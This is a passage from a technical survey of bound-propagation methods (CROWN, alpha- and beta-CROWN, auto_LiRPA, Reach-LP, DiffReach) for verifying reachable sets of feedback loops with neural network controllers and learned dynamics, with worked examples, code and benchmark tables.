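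The lower bound also depends on how the program computes the ranges of the hidden neurons. If it uses interval arithmetic to save time, it loses the dependence in these intermediate bounds and treats the plant neuron as unstable, even on the joint graph. The lower bound then becomes x − 2/3 with slope 1, and its minimum is −5/3, although the final pass keeps the dependence.

### Putting the requirement into the graph

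Suppose the question is whether the state in the example ever increases. The quantity to bound is then x′ − x. Subtracting the separate ranges gives an upper limit of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, which proves nothing. If the subtraction is a node of the graph, it sends −1 to the state, and this cancels the 1 from the skip connection. What remains is the network's predicted change:

x′ − x = −0.5x + 0.5h − 0.5

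The upper line for h gives −0.25x − 0.25, which is at most 0, so the state never increases. The lower line with slope 1 gives −0.5, the true minimum, whereas slope 0 would give a lower limit of −1. Slope 0 was better for bounding the next state itself, so the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded.

Xu and colleagues used the graph similarly when training image classifiers, adding the training loss as the last node and bounding it directly. This requires only one backward pass, whereas the earlier approach needed one row of coefficients for each class, or 200 rows for Tiny ImageNet. They also proved that, given the same limits on the class scores, the direct bound on the cross-entropy loss is at least as tight as the earlier approach's bound.

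Li and colleagues apply the idea to stability, where the requirement compares the value of an energy-like function V at the next state with its value at the current one. The graph contains V twice, along with the controller and the plant, and all of them depend on the current state.

### Writing the loop for the current tools

The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes the interface of alpha-beta-CROWN as of 2026. The user writes the loop as a module in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. One of their examples returns the state plus a time step times a network of the state, and another calls a controller before the dynamics. Combining the two gives this module:

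```python
class ClosedLoop(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, controller, net, dt):
        super().__init__()
        self.controller = controller
        self.net = net
        self.dt = dt

    def forward(self, x):
        u = self.controller(x)
        z = torch.cat((x, u), dim=1)
        return x + self.dt * self.net(z)
```

The module contains no code specific to bounds and can also simulate the loop. The network predicts a rate of change, which the module multiplies by the time step dt.

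The module has to follow two rules. It must return a single tensor (PyTorch's term for an array of numbers), so a user who wants to bound several quantities concatenates them. And the first dimension of every input must be a batch dimension, which the module must leave unchanged. This dimension lets one call handle many states, and it is why the code above joins x and u along dimension 1, counting from 0. A few more lines set the starting box and request the bounds:

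```python
x = input_vars(2)
y = output_vars(2)
solver = ABCrownSolver(loop, x, y)
box = IOConstraints(
    input_vars=x,
    input_constraints=(x >= [-1.0, -1.0]) & (x <= [1.0, 1.0]))
result = solver.compute_bounds(constraints=box, objective=y)
```

Here `loop` is an instance of the module with two state variables. The result contains a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the next state. With `return_linear_bounds=True`, it also contains the coefficients and constants of the linear bounds. By default, the solver keeps splitting the box for up to 360 seconds to improve the limits. Setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 skips the splitting and returns the plain CROWN bound.

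To prove a requirement instead of computing bounds, the user calls `verify` and adds a condition on y. The condition must use < or >, because the interface doesn't accept ≤ or ≥ for outputs. The solver can also minimize or maximize an objective, but only if it is a linear combination of the solver's variables. Li and colleagues advise computing a nonlinear objective, such as a quadratic cost, inside the module and returning it as an additional output.

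The supported operations cover most of what a learned loop contains. They include the four basic arithmetic operations, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms, sine, cosine, tangent and arctangent. The activation functions include ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and hardtanh, which clips a value at fixed limits as a saturated motor does. The list also includes matrix products, convolutions, sums, maxima, softmax, and operations that reshape, join or slice tensors.

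The choice among these operations can affect the bound. If a program treats x·x on [−1, 1] as a product of two separate factors, its McCormick lower bound can fall to −3, as it can for xy. The list also includes a square operation, which a program can relax as a convex curve, using the tangent at 0 to get a lower bound of 0. For purely affine parts of the loop, the form of the expression makes no difference apart from rounding.

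According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, to add an operation outside the list, the user writes a class with the rules for bounding it and wraps the operation in a PyTorch function that the library can recognize when it reads the graph. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the central rule in that class takes the coefficient matrices of the operation's output and returns one lower and one upper matrix for each input, plus the constants. The library does the rest of the graph algorithm.

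Users can also call auto_LiRPA directly, which gives more control over a single pass. They choose a method by name: "IBP" uses only interval arithmetic, "CROWN-IBP" uses interval arithmetic for the hidden neurons' ranges and then runs one backward pass from the output, and "CROWN" runs backward passes for the hidden neurons too. In the worked example with slope 1, these methods give lower limits of −2, −5/3 and −1.5, respectively. Users can also supply their own ranges for hidden neurons through another argument, and the library keeps the tighter of the supplied and computed ranges. It can also return the coefficients at chosen nodes, so an engineer can read off Q, the bound's coefficient on the control input.

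The benefit of the joint graph is lost if the user bounds the controller in one call and passes the resulting box to a second call for the dynamics network, because the second graph treats u as an independent input. The program then bounds the dynamics over the whole box of control inputs, however tight its settings are.

### Predicting the next state or predicting the change

A dynamics network can also predict the next state directly, x′ = F(x, u), without a skip connection. In the residual form, the skip connection is exact and only the change passes through ReLUs, but this doesn't guarantee tighter bounds. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compare the two forms on the same plant. Li and colleagues use a residual model in their first example but don't give a reason related to bounds.

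Small networks built by hand can favour either form. Take the plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −0.8x and x in [−1, 1]. The true next state is 0.2x, which never exceeds 0.2. Four networks that compute this plant exactly on the joint graph have different upper limits, even with the best slope for each ReLU:

| Model | Formula for x′ | Best upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(u + 1) − 1 | 0.5 |
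| Residual | x + ReLU(u + 1) − 1 | 0.2 |
| Direct | ReLU(x + u) − ReLU(−x − u) | 0.2 |
| Residual | x + ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) | 0.4 |

In the first two rows, the control input passes through a neuron that is always active, since u + 1 is never below 0.2. The direct model passes the state through two unstable neurons, while the residual model passes it along the skip connection without error. In the last two rows, the direct model does better because it adds x and u before its ReLUs, so most of the state cancels before reaching them. The residual model passes u alone through two unstable neurons, and their error remains when the program adds x.

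The pattern that a real network resembles depends on its training. A short time step favours the residual form, because the state changes little and a direct network has to reproduce almost all of it through its layers. With a long time step and a strongly damped plant, the next state may hardly depend on the current one. A residual network must then learn to subtract x, and any relaxation error in that subtraction stays in the bound. The factor dt shrinks the network's relaxation error, but it does not help by itself, because a smaller dt does not reduce the rate of change that the network has to predict.

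Image classifiers give some indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 images to have tight bounds, then measured the share of test images whose label the program could not prove correct when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The share was 66.6 percent for a plain seven-layer convolutional network and slightly higher for the three networks with skip connections, at 67.6 percent for DenseNet, which concatenates earlier results, and 67.8 and 68.3 percent for WideResNet and ResNeXt, which add them. The networks also differ in size and many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of skip connections. A direct test for control would train dynamics networks with and without skip connections on the same recorded motion until they predict equally well, then bound both with the same controller over the same boxes.

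## From 2020: optimized relaxation slopes and split constraints

In the worked example, u = −ReLU(x) and x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + u + 1), the joint graph gave a lower bound of −1.5 because the lower line of the controller's ReLU had slope 1. Slope 0 would have given the true minimum, −1. The best slope isn't known in advance, but a program can search for it while computing the bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) did this with gradient steps, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. A year later, beta-CROWN added a way to use split constraints, which fix the sign of a neuron's input. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines the two methods.

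### Improving slopes by gradient steps

Leave the slope α of the controller's ReLU open. The plant neuron is always active in this example, so x′ = 0.5x + 0.5h − 0.5, where h = ReLU(x). Replacing h with its lower line αx gives

x′ ≥ (0.5 + 0.5α)x − 0.5

Over [−1, 1], the bound is smallest at x = −1, where it equals −1 − 0.5α. The derivative of this minimum with respect to α is −0.5, so the minimum rises as α falls. Starting from α = 1, a gradient step of size 0.5 lowers α to 0.75 and raises the minimum to −1.375. Three more steps bring α to 0 and the minimum to its exact value, −1. A fifth step would make α negative, and the line αx would then lie above the ReLU for negative x. The program therefore moves any slope outside [0, 1] back to the nearest end of the interval, which makes this a projected gradient method.

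For a network with many unstable neurons, α stands for the list of all their slopes and L(x, α) for the resulting linear lower bound. The program looks for

max over α in [0, 1] of min over x in B of L(x, α)

The inner minimum has the closed formula for a box, and automatic differentiation supplies the gradient with respect to α. (*Fast and Complete* prints a minimum over α here, which would select the loosest bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, print the maximum.)

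Every choice of slopes in [0, 1] gives a sound bound, though a poor choice gives a looser one. The search can therefore stop after any step, and the program can return the best bound found so far.

### Separate slopes for each bounded quantity

The same ReLU also affects the range of the plant neuron's input, p = x − h + 1. An upper limit on p requires the lower line of h:

p ≤ (1 − α)x + 1 ≤ 2 − α

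This upper limit is tightest at α = 1, where it equals the true maximum of 1, while the lower limit on x′ was tightest at α = 0. The program can use a different α for each limit because it computes them in separate backward passes and both lines are valid.

In this example the upper limit on p makes no difference, since p is never negative. It does matter if the plant responds more strongly and the constant is smaller:

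u = −ReLU(x), x′ = x − 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5)

The true minimum of x′ is still −1. The input p = x − h + 0.5 now has a lower limit of −0.5, so the plant neuron is unstable. Its upper limit is 1.5 − α′, where α′ is the slope of the controller's ReLU in the pass that bounds p. CROWN's area rule sets α′ to 0, which gives the range [−0.5, 1.5] and the upper line 0.75(p + 0.5). Substituting this line gives

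x′ ≥ −0.5x + 1.5h − 1.5

The best slope for h in this final pass is 1/3, which cancels x and leaves −1.5. With α′ = 1, the range of p shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], its upper line becomes 0.5(p + 0.5), and the bound is

x′ ≥ h − 1

Slope 0 for h then gives exactly −1.

| Slope for the range of p (α′) | Slope in the final pass (α) | Lower limit on x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, by the area rule | 0, by the area rule | −2 |
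| 0, by the area rule | 1/3, optimized | −1.5 |
| 0.29, shared | 0.29, shared | −1.41 |
| 1, optimized | 0, optimized | −1 |

The third row shows the best bound that a single slope for both passes can achieve. Reaching the bound in the last row requires separate slopes and optimizing the intermediate bound too. Gradients make this possible because the final bound depends on the range of p, which depends on α′. In a closed loop, changing a slope in the controller can therefore narrow the ranges of neurons in the dynamics network.

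The number of slopes grows quickly with network size. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, every neuron in the second layer needs 1,000 slopes for its lower limit and 1,000 for its upper limit, and every neuron in the third layer needs twice as many. The intermediate bounds therefore need six million slopes, about three times the number of weights between the hidden layers. Wang and colleagues reduce this to about 6,000 by letting all neurons in a layer share the slopes used to compute their ranges. For L layers of d neurons, sharing reduces the total from order L²d² to order L²d. The shared slopes are a compromise between neurons that may need different values.

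Each gradient step also repeats the bound computation and differentiates through it, which requires keeping the coefficient matrices in memory. A less demanding option is to compute the intermediate bounds once and optimize only the slopes in the final pass. In the example, the bound then stops improving at −1.5.

### The linear-programming limit

Before 2020, many verifiers computed bounds with linear programming, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The linear program has a variable for every neuron. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, it includes the constraints that h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h lies on or below the upper line. These constraints form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU.

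A backward pass uses only one lower line at a time, αz, which is a weighted average of the lines 0 and z, but the best slopes give the same answer as the linear program when both use the same intermediate bounds. The second row with an optimized slope shows why. The linear program minimizes −0.5x + 1.5h − 1.5 under h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x, and its minimum is −1.5 at x = h = 0. The slope 1/3 is the weight on h ≥ x, called a dual variable in optimization, that proves this value is the minimum.

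A linear program has to hold the intermediate bounds fixed, because the upper line of a ReLU depends on the limits of its input. If those limits were variables too, the program would contain products and quotients of variables. Alpha-CROWN doesn't have to hold them fixed, which is how it reaches −1 in the example. Xu and colleagues plot the same effect for a trained network. With slopes from a simple rule, the backward bound was much looser than the linear program's. Within 200 gradient steps, it became tighter than the linear program's bound, which still used the original intermediate bounds. A new linear program built on the improved bounds gave only a slightly tighter result.

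For fixed intermediate bounds, though, no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can give tighter bounds than the linear program, because the triangle is the smallest convex region containing the graph of one ReLU. Wang and colleagues call this the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. It is why the direct model ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(u + 1) − 1, with u = −0.8x, had an upper limit of 0.5 instead of 0.2 even with the best slopes. The relaxation doesn't capture the fact that the first two terms always add up to x, which involves two neurons at once. Some verifiers, such as PRIMA, capture facts like this by adding constraints on groups of neurons. Splitting the problem at x = 0 also works.

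### A multiplier for a neuron's sign

To split on a ReLU, a verifier considers separately the cases where the neuron's input z is at least zero and where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, but the states with z ≥ 0 rarely form a box. If a controller neuron has the input 2x₁ + x₂, the split cuts the box along a slanted line, and the closed formula for the minimum no longer applies to either piece. Alpha-CROWN therefore minimizes over the whole box and ignores the condition on z.

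In the original example, the controller's ReLU has the input x, so a program could cut the box in half. Suppose it keeps the whole box instead. In the case x ≥ 0, h equals x and the next state is x − 0.5, which has a minimum of −1.5 over the box. This bound is worse than the −1 obtained without any split, and it occurs at x = −1, a state that the case excludes.

Beta-CROWN corrects this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For every state with x ≥ 0, the product βx is non-negative, so subtracting it gives a valid lower bound:

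x′ ≥ x − 0.5 − βx = (1 − β)x − 0.5

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is −0.5 − |1 − β|. At β = 1 it is −0.5, the true minimum among states with x ≥ 0. For negative x, the program adds βx instead. Since h = 0 there, the bound is (0.5 + β)x − 0.5, and its minimum over the box is −1 at β = 0. The lower of the two results, −1, is the true minimum over the box.

In a larger graph, the program makes this correction during the backward pass. After replacing a split neuron's output with its input z, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the case requires z ≥ 0, and adds β if it requires z < 0. The pass then continues towards the state. Each split neuron has its own β, and the program adjusts these multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the bound without the correction. Wang and colleagues note that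 for fixed β, the computation is of the same order as CROWN's.

With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes and multipliers provably give exactly the optimum of the linear program that includes the split constraints. The single-neuron limit still applies to neurons that remain unstable. Once every unstable neuron is split, no relaxation is left and the bound is exact.

The program can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory cases. Suppose it used interval arithmetic to obtain the range [−1, 2] for the plant neuron's input p, and then split that neuron as well. One of the four resulting cases requires x ≥ 0 and p < 0, but p is always 1 when x ≥ 0. The plant neuron outputs 0 in this case, so x′ = x, and the multiplier for p < 0 gives x′ ≥ x + β. This lower bound grows without limit as β grows, which can happen only if the case contains no states, so the program can discard it.

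Xu and colleagues' 2020 method had no such multipliers. They proved that its backward bounds could fail to settle a problem even after every ReLU had been split, because the method did not detect cases whose split constraints contradicted each other. To handle these cases, their verifier called a linear-programming solver once the list of undecided cases had grown to 12,000.

### Speed and tightness on image classifiers

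Both papers tested their methods on three CIFAR-10 classifiers called Base, Wide and Deep. For each image, the verifier had to prove that no allowed change to the pixels would produce one particular wrong label. Wang and colleagues give average times over 100 problems per network, with a limit of one hour each. The three verifiers below use versions of the same rule, BaBSR, to choose which neuron to split, and differ mainly in how they compute bounds. The percentages are the share of problems that reached the time limit.

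| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| Beta-CROWN | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6 s (0%) |

Most of the gain over linear programming comes from computing many bounds at once on a graphics processor. On the Base network, the linear-programming verifier examined about 1,000 cases per problem, or one every two seconds, while Beta-CROWN examined about 510,000, or more than 2,000 per second. The other verifiers' times came from their own authors, so differences in hardware also affect the comparison.

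Bounds also became tighter, although these results reflect splitting as well as the slopes. On a handwritten-digit network trained to resist attacks, plain CROWN verified the label for 1 percent of the test images. PRIMA reached 44.5 percent. A verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex relaxation that takes more computation, reached 43.4 percent at over 20 hours per image. Beta-CROWN with splitting reached 70.5 percent at 21 seconds per image. Attacks set an upper limit of 76.5 percent for any verifier. The combined tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the 2021 international competition for neural network verifiers.

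### Optimized slopes on closed-loop graphs

Li and colleagues describe the usual procedure for control, in which the verifier splits the box of states instead of individual neurons. Each half is also a box, so the split needs no multiplier, but optimized slopes still help. Akinwande and colleagues do split controller neurons, and their verifier CLIPPER applies both alpha and beta to a graph that covers many time steps.

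CLIPPER also uses free slopes for the plant's equations. In its model of a unicycle, speed and heading appear together in terms such as x₄ cos x₃. CROWN's standard method would relax the cosine and the product separately. CLIPPER instead stores lower and upper values for the whole term on a grid of points. For a lower bound, it can choose any slope in each variable and then set the constant as high as the stored lower values allow. Because the constant is set after the slope, any slope gives a sound bound, even one outside [0, 1], and gradient steps can optimize these slopes like those of a ReLU.

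The unicycle experiment compared this grid relaxation with the standard one, giving each 50 gradient steps and no splitting. At time step 15, the reachable set had a volume of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ with the standard relaxation and 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ with the grid relaxation. Since the state has four variables, the sides of the larger box are about 35 percent longer on average. The grid relaxation took 12 seconds and the standard one 88. Akinwande and colleagues included no run with unoptimized slopes, so the experiment measures the effect of the choice of relaxation but not the gain from optimizing. The plant is also a set of equations, so how much optimized slopes tighten the bounds for a dynamics network remains to be measured.

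### A common slope for the lower and upper bounds

Some programs deliberately give up part of this freedom. Shen and Chou's DiffReach requires the lower and upper linear bounds on a network's output to have the same coefficients. The bounds then differ only in their constants, so they enclose the output in a linear function plus a fixed interval. DiffReach represents all its reachable sets in this form, including those it computes from a plant's equations, so it can use a network's output bounds directly in the next calculation. Converting them to a box first would lose the dependence on the state.

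Giving both lines of every ReLU the same slope, as Fast-Lin did, is one way to meet the requirement. In the original example, the upper line of the controller's ReLU has slope 0.5. Using 0.5 for the lower line as well gives

0.75x − 0.5 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.75x − 0.25

The resulting range is [−1.25, 0.5], while separate slopes give the exact range, [−1, 0.5]. Their lower bound is 0.5x − 0.5, and their upper bound is still 0.75x − 0.25. The gap between the two bounds shrinks to zero at x = −1, which a band of fixed height cannot reproduce.

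A common slope of 0 would also give the exact range, with bounds of 0.5x − 0.5 and 0.5x. But the band between these bounds is 0.5 high instead of 0.25, and the next time step treats the position within the band as unrelated to x. The slope that gives the tightest box at this step may therefore lead to a looser box at a later step.

Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with CROWN over ten time steps of a randomly initialized dynamics network. DiffReach was about 100 times faster, but its sets were slightly larger. Shen and Chou attribute the larger sets to the fact that CROWN propagates bounds jointly across time steps, but they did not test the effect of the common slope separately. In another test, 20 iterations of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume of DiffReach's sets from 91.9 to 18.2 and increased the running time from 2 to 108 milliseconds. They do not say that this refinement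 adjusts the relaxation slopes, so the result is not evidence that alpha-CROWN's optimization works under the common-slope requirement.

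## From 2020: relaxing the controller alone and partitioning the initial set

Better slopes tighten the bounds on a given box of states. So does partitioning, in which the program cuts the box into smaller cells, bounds each cell separately and returns the union of the results. Around 2020, researchers began to combine partitioning with CROWN on feedback loops, at first only for loops with a neural network controller and a known linear plant.

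### Bounding the controller and computing the plant exactly

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, brought CROWN into the loop for plants of the form

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + c

where A and B are known matrices and c is a known vector. CROWN supplies two linear functions that bound the controller over the current box of states, with one row per control input:

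K_L x + k_L ≤ π(x) ≤ K_U x + k_U

As before, the row v selects the quantity to bound. The product q = vB has one entry per control input, which is the amount by which v·x_{t+1} changes when that input grows by one. For an upper bound, the program uses the controller's upper function where q is positive and its lower function where q is negative:

v·x_{t+1} ≤ (vA + q⁺K_U + q⁻K_L) x_t + q⁺k_U + q⁻k_L + v·c

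Write M for the bracket and n for the constants after it. Over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths ε_i, the largest value of the right-hand side is

M·x₀ + Σ ε_i |M_i| + n

For the lower bound, the program swaps the controller's two functions and subtracts the sum instead of adding it. It uses the plant's matrices without approximation, so the error of one step comes from relaxing the controller and from storing the result as a box.

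Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u, with the controller u = −ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1]. The true next states fill [−1, 0]. The control input also lies in [−1, 0], and a method that applies both extremes at every state gets [−2, 1]. CROWN's bounds on the controller are −(x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ −αx, with α in [0, 1]. Adding x gives 0.5x − 0.5 ≤ x′ ≤ (1 − α)x, so the next states lie in [−1, 1 − α], which is the exact range when α = 1.

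For a linear plant, this is nearly the same as the backward pass on the joint graph, with the plant as one affine node. The two can differ when several control inputs depend on the same neuron. Suppose both inputs of a plant equal ReLU(x) and q = (1, −1), so their effects cancel. The formula uses the neuron's upper line for one input and its lower line for the other, which leaves an error. The joint pass adds the two coefficients first, which gives zero.

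The method also covers noise and motor limits. In the longer paper, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett and colleagues widen the box over which CROWN bounds the controller to allow for sensor noise, and add the worst noise values to n. They express a motor's limits with two extra ReLUs, since

clip(u) = u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(u − u_min))

Both of these ReLUs need a lower line of slope 0, or the relaxed controller could exceed the limits. In the worked example, the line h ≥ x similarly allowed a control input of 1, which the controller never applies.

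### Plants that are not linear

If the plant's equations also contain a polynomial f(x), the upper bound becomes the maximum of M·x + v·f(x) + n, which no longer has a closed formula and can be NP-hard to find. Everett and colleagues introduce new variables for products of states, so that x₁x₂x₃x₄ becomes s₁s₂, and bound the resulting quadratic problem with semidefinite programming. They tested this on the Duffing oscillator, a spring whose force has a cubic term, for six time steps. The resulting sets contained all the sampled states but were looser than those for linear plants.

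*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) handles more general equations in continuous time. CROWN bounds the control input, and a function derived from the plant's equations turns bounds on the state and control into bounds on the rates of change. This gives a system with twice as many variables, a lower and an upper bound for each state. Simulating this larger system once gives bounds that enclose every trajectory of the closed loop.

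Both methods start from equations for the dynamics. When a neural network replaces those equations, the obvious extension of the 2021 formula has three steps. First, CROWN bounds the controller, which gives a box of control inputs. Second, it bounds the dynamics network over all pairs (x, u) from the state and control boxes, which gives coefficients P on the state and Q on the control input. Third, the controller's linear bounds replace u. This substitution keeps the control input's dependence on the state, so terms in x and u can cancel in the final sum.

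The dependence inside the dynamics network is lost, however, because its hidden neurons get ranges that cover pairs (x, u) the loop never produces. In the worked example, x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + u + 1) with u = −ReLU(x), boxing the control input made the plant neuron unstable and gave

x′ ≥ (2/3)x − u/3 − 2/3

Replacing the box with the controller's linear bound −u ≥ αx gives a minimum of −4/3 − α/3, which is −4/3 at the best slope. The joint graph, which keeps that neuron active, reached −1 with the same slope. In a larger dynamics network, any hidden neuron can become unstable in this way, and wide ranges in one layer widen those in the next.

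### Why smaller cells tighten the bounds

Cutting the example's box at x = 0 removes the problem. The controller's ReLU is inactive on [−1, 0] and active on [0, 1], and the plant neuron is active on both. No unstable neuron is left, so there is no slope to choose, and the linear bounds give the exact ranges over the two cells, [−1, −0.5] and [−0.5, 0.5]. Their union is [−1, 0.5], the true range over the whole box.

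| Method | Whole box | Two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 1] | [−1.5, 1] |
| Control input boxed, plant bounded linearly | [−4/3, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] |
| Joint graph, lower slope 1 | [−1.5, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] |
| Joint graph, optimized slopes | [−1, 0.5] | [−1, 0.5] |

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds even when every operation is linear. It needs ever smaller cells to approach a range that linear bounds reach with two cells.

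In larger networks, a single cut rarely makes everything linear, but smaller cells still help. Some neurons become stable because their input no longer changes sign within the cell, and the remaining relaxations cover narrower ranges. Halving the range of an unstable ReLU halves its largest error, and for smooth operations such as tanh, halving a short range cuts the error to about a quarter.

With two state variables, a neuron in the controller's first layer changes sign along a straight line in the state plane. If the initial set is divided into a 10 by 10 grid, that line passes through the interior of at most 19 cells, so the neuron is stable in at least 81 of the 100. Deeper neurons change sign along bent lines, and their computed ranges are wider, so they stay unstable in more cells.

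Jafarpour and colleagues note that the relaxation becomes tighter as the interval shrinks, but with CROWN's area rule, a smaller interval can give a looser bound. On the box [−1, 0.9], the rule gives the controller's ReLU slope 0, and the joint graph's lower bound is −1, which is exact. Shrinking the box to [−0.8, 0.9] switches the slope to 1, and the lower bound drops to −1.3, although the true minimum rises to −0.9. The old bound of −1 still holds for every state in the smaller box, so splitting never loosens the bound if the program keeps the better of the two.

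### Grids and guided splits

The simplest partition is a uniform grid. Everett and colleagues propagate each cell through all time steps separately, then take the union of the resulting sets at each step. Ten cells per axis make 100 cells for two state variables and a million for six. In their quadrotor test, which has six state variables, one cell took 0.11 seconds and 16 cells took 1.74, so the time grows in proportion to the number of cells. At that rate, a million cells would take about 30 hours. A graphics processor can lower the time per cell by bounding many cells at once, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

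Many of those cells don't affect the overall limits. Suppose a program cuts the example's box into three equal cells and uses slope 1. The middle cell, [−1/3, 1/3], still contains the kink of the controller's ReLU, and its bound of [−5/6, −1/6] is wider than the true [−2/3, −1/6]. But the bounds for the outer cells are exact and reach from −1 to 0.5, so refining the middle cell can't change the overall limits.

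Xiang, Tran and colleagues built an algorithm on this observation in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020). It first runs a sample of inputs through the controller network and records the smallest box around the outputs. It then treats the whole input set as one cell and bounds the network's outputs over it with interval arithmetic. If a cell's output bound lies inside the sampled box, the algorithm leaves that cell whole. Otherwise it cuts the cell in half and bounds both halves, until the cells are narrower than a chosen tolerance. Because the samples only determine where to cut, a poor sample adds computation but leaves the bounds sound for every part of the input set.

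The order in which cells are split matters if time is short. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (2020), Everett, Habibi and How always split the cell whose bound extends furthest beyond the sampled box. They called this greedy simulation-guided partitioning, and the longer 2021 paper applies it to feedback loops. The program simulates the sampled states through the loop and records a box around them at every time step. It stops refining a cell only if the cell's bounds lie inside the sampled boxes at all steps.

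In practice, this test alone would never end the search. In the example, a thousand random states might produce next states from −0.999 to 0.499. The exact bound for any cell containing x = −1 reaches −1, which is outside that range, however small the cell is. Everett and colleagues therefore also allow a limit on time or the number of cells.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which looks for the states from which a loop enters a given region, compares the two strategies directly. On a plant with two state variables, guided partitioning reduced the error faster than a uniform grid. It concentrated on the regions that caused most of the excess and skipped those far from the true set. It reached the best result the method could achieve, for which the uniform grid needed 100 by 100 cells. Some excess remained because the shapes used to store the sets could not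 follow the true set more closely. Later verifiers choose their cuts according to the requirement to be proved and need no sampled box.

### The 2021 experiments

The main test of Everett and colleagues used a double integrator, a point mass on a line whose state is its position and velocity and whose control input is its acceleration:

x_{t+1} = [1 1; 0 1] x_t + [0.5; 1] u_t

The runs covered five one-second steps. The controller had two hidden layers of five ReLUs each and was trained on 2,420 decisions by a model predictive controller to imitate it. A model predictive controller plans ahead by solving an optimization problem at every step. Everett and colleagues measured error by dividing the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest upright box around sampled states, then subtracting 1, so a perfect box would have an error near 0.

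The linear method is called Reach-LP. The strongest earlier method, Reach-SDP, analyzes the controller and plant together using semidefinite programming. In the first two rows below, the method computes a box of control inputs and then bounds the plant separately.

| Method | Cells for the initial set | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN on the controller, then a box | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
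| Simulation-guided intervals on the controller, then a box | 1 | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 670.26 s | 12 |

The first and third rows both use CROWN on the same controller and take about the same time. Keeping the control input as a function of the state made the error about 400 times smaller. Splitting the initial set into 16 cells then reduced the error by another factor of 47 but took about 16 times as much computation.

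Everett and colleagues claim a fivefold cut in conservatism, meaning the excess size of the computed sets, with 150 times less computation than Reach-SDP. The figures in the table give factors of about 6 and 160. But this comparison partitions the initial set for the linear method and not for Reach-SDP. With 16 cells each, Reach-SDP is nearly three times tighter and takes about 2,500 times as long. The claim is therefore about which method does best in a short computing time, and in that sense it holds on this plant. The partitioned linear method's error of 34 is still far from tight, since the computed box has 35 times the area of the sampled one and sides about six times as long on average.

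The conference paper had reported a tenfold reduction in half the time. Between the two versions, Everett and colleagues replaced a linear-programming solver with the closed-form formula for M·x over a box. Both methods return the same sets, but with 16 cells the formula cut the time from 3.3 seconds to 0.27 seconds.

With ten hidden layers in the controller, Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800. On a quadrotor whose controller had two layers of 32 neurons, Reach-LP bounded twelve steps in 0.11 seconds, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances. The largest plant, a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables, took about 25 seconds. Partitioning its initial set with a grid would be impractical, since even two cells per axis would make about 10⁸¹ cells. Everett and colleagues recommend partitioning for initial sets that are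 large but have few dimensions.

Spare computation time can also be used to bound more directions. The row v can combine several state variables, and each additional direction cuts a corner off the axis-aligned box. In the double integrator test, sets with 8 and 35 faces were tighter than the four-faced box, and computation time grew in proportion to the number of faces.

All of these tests used known equations for the plant. The tests support relaxing the controller jointly with a linear plant, but they don't measure how much looser the bounds would be if a dynamics network were bounded separately from the controller.

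### Splitting on a graphics processor

DiffReach, the 2026 program that keeps one shared slope for its lower and upper bounds, can bound many cells in parallel and supports learned plants. Shen and Chou compare splitting with the gradient-based refinement mentioned earlier:

| Refinement | Volume of the reachable set | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.94 | 2.1 ms |
| 8 splits of the initial set | 27.56 | 4.8 ms |
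| 20 gradient iterations | 18.18 | 108.4 ms |

Eight splits cut the volume to less than a third. The time only slightly more than doubled, because the processor had spare capacity. The comparison includes only one number of splits, so it is unclear whether a finer split would have beaten the gradient iterations within their 108 milliseconds.

Shen and Chou don't name the system behind these figures, and the gradient refinement may have changed more than the bounds. Their motion planner applies it to the best candidate plan to shrink the reachable set, which may alter the robot's intended actions. If the 20 iterations also changed the plan here, then 18.18 is the volume for a different plan and is little evidence of how tight the bounds are on the original one. Shen and Chou do, however, describe the result as an improvement in tightness. The splitting row doesn't have this problem, because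 splitting the initial set leaves the loop unchanged.

They give more detail for a planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. The joint velocities could deviate by up to 0.1 radians per second, and the program bounded 100 steps of 0.01 seconds each. The table gives the width of the arm tip's reachable region in each direction of the plane.

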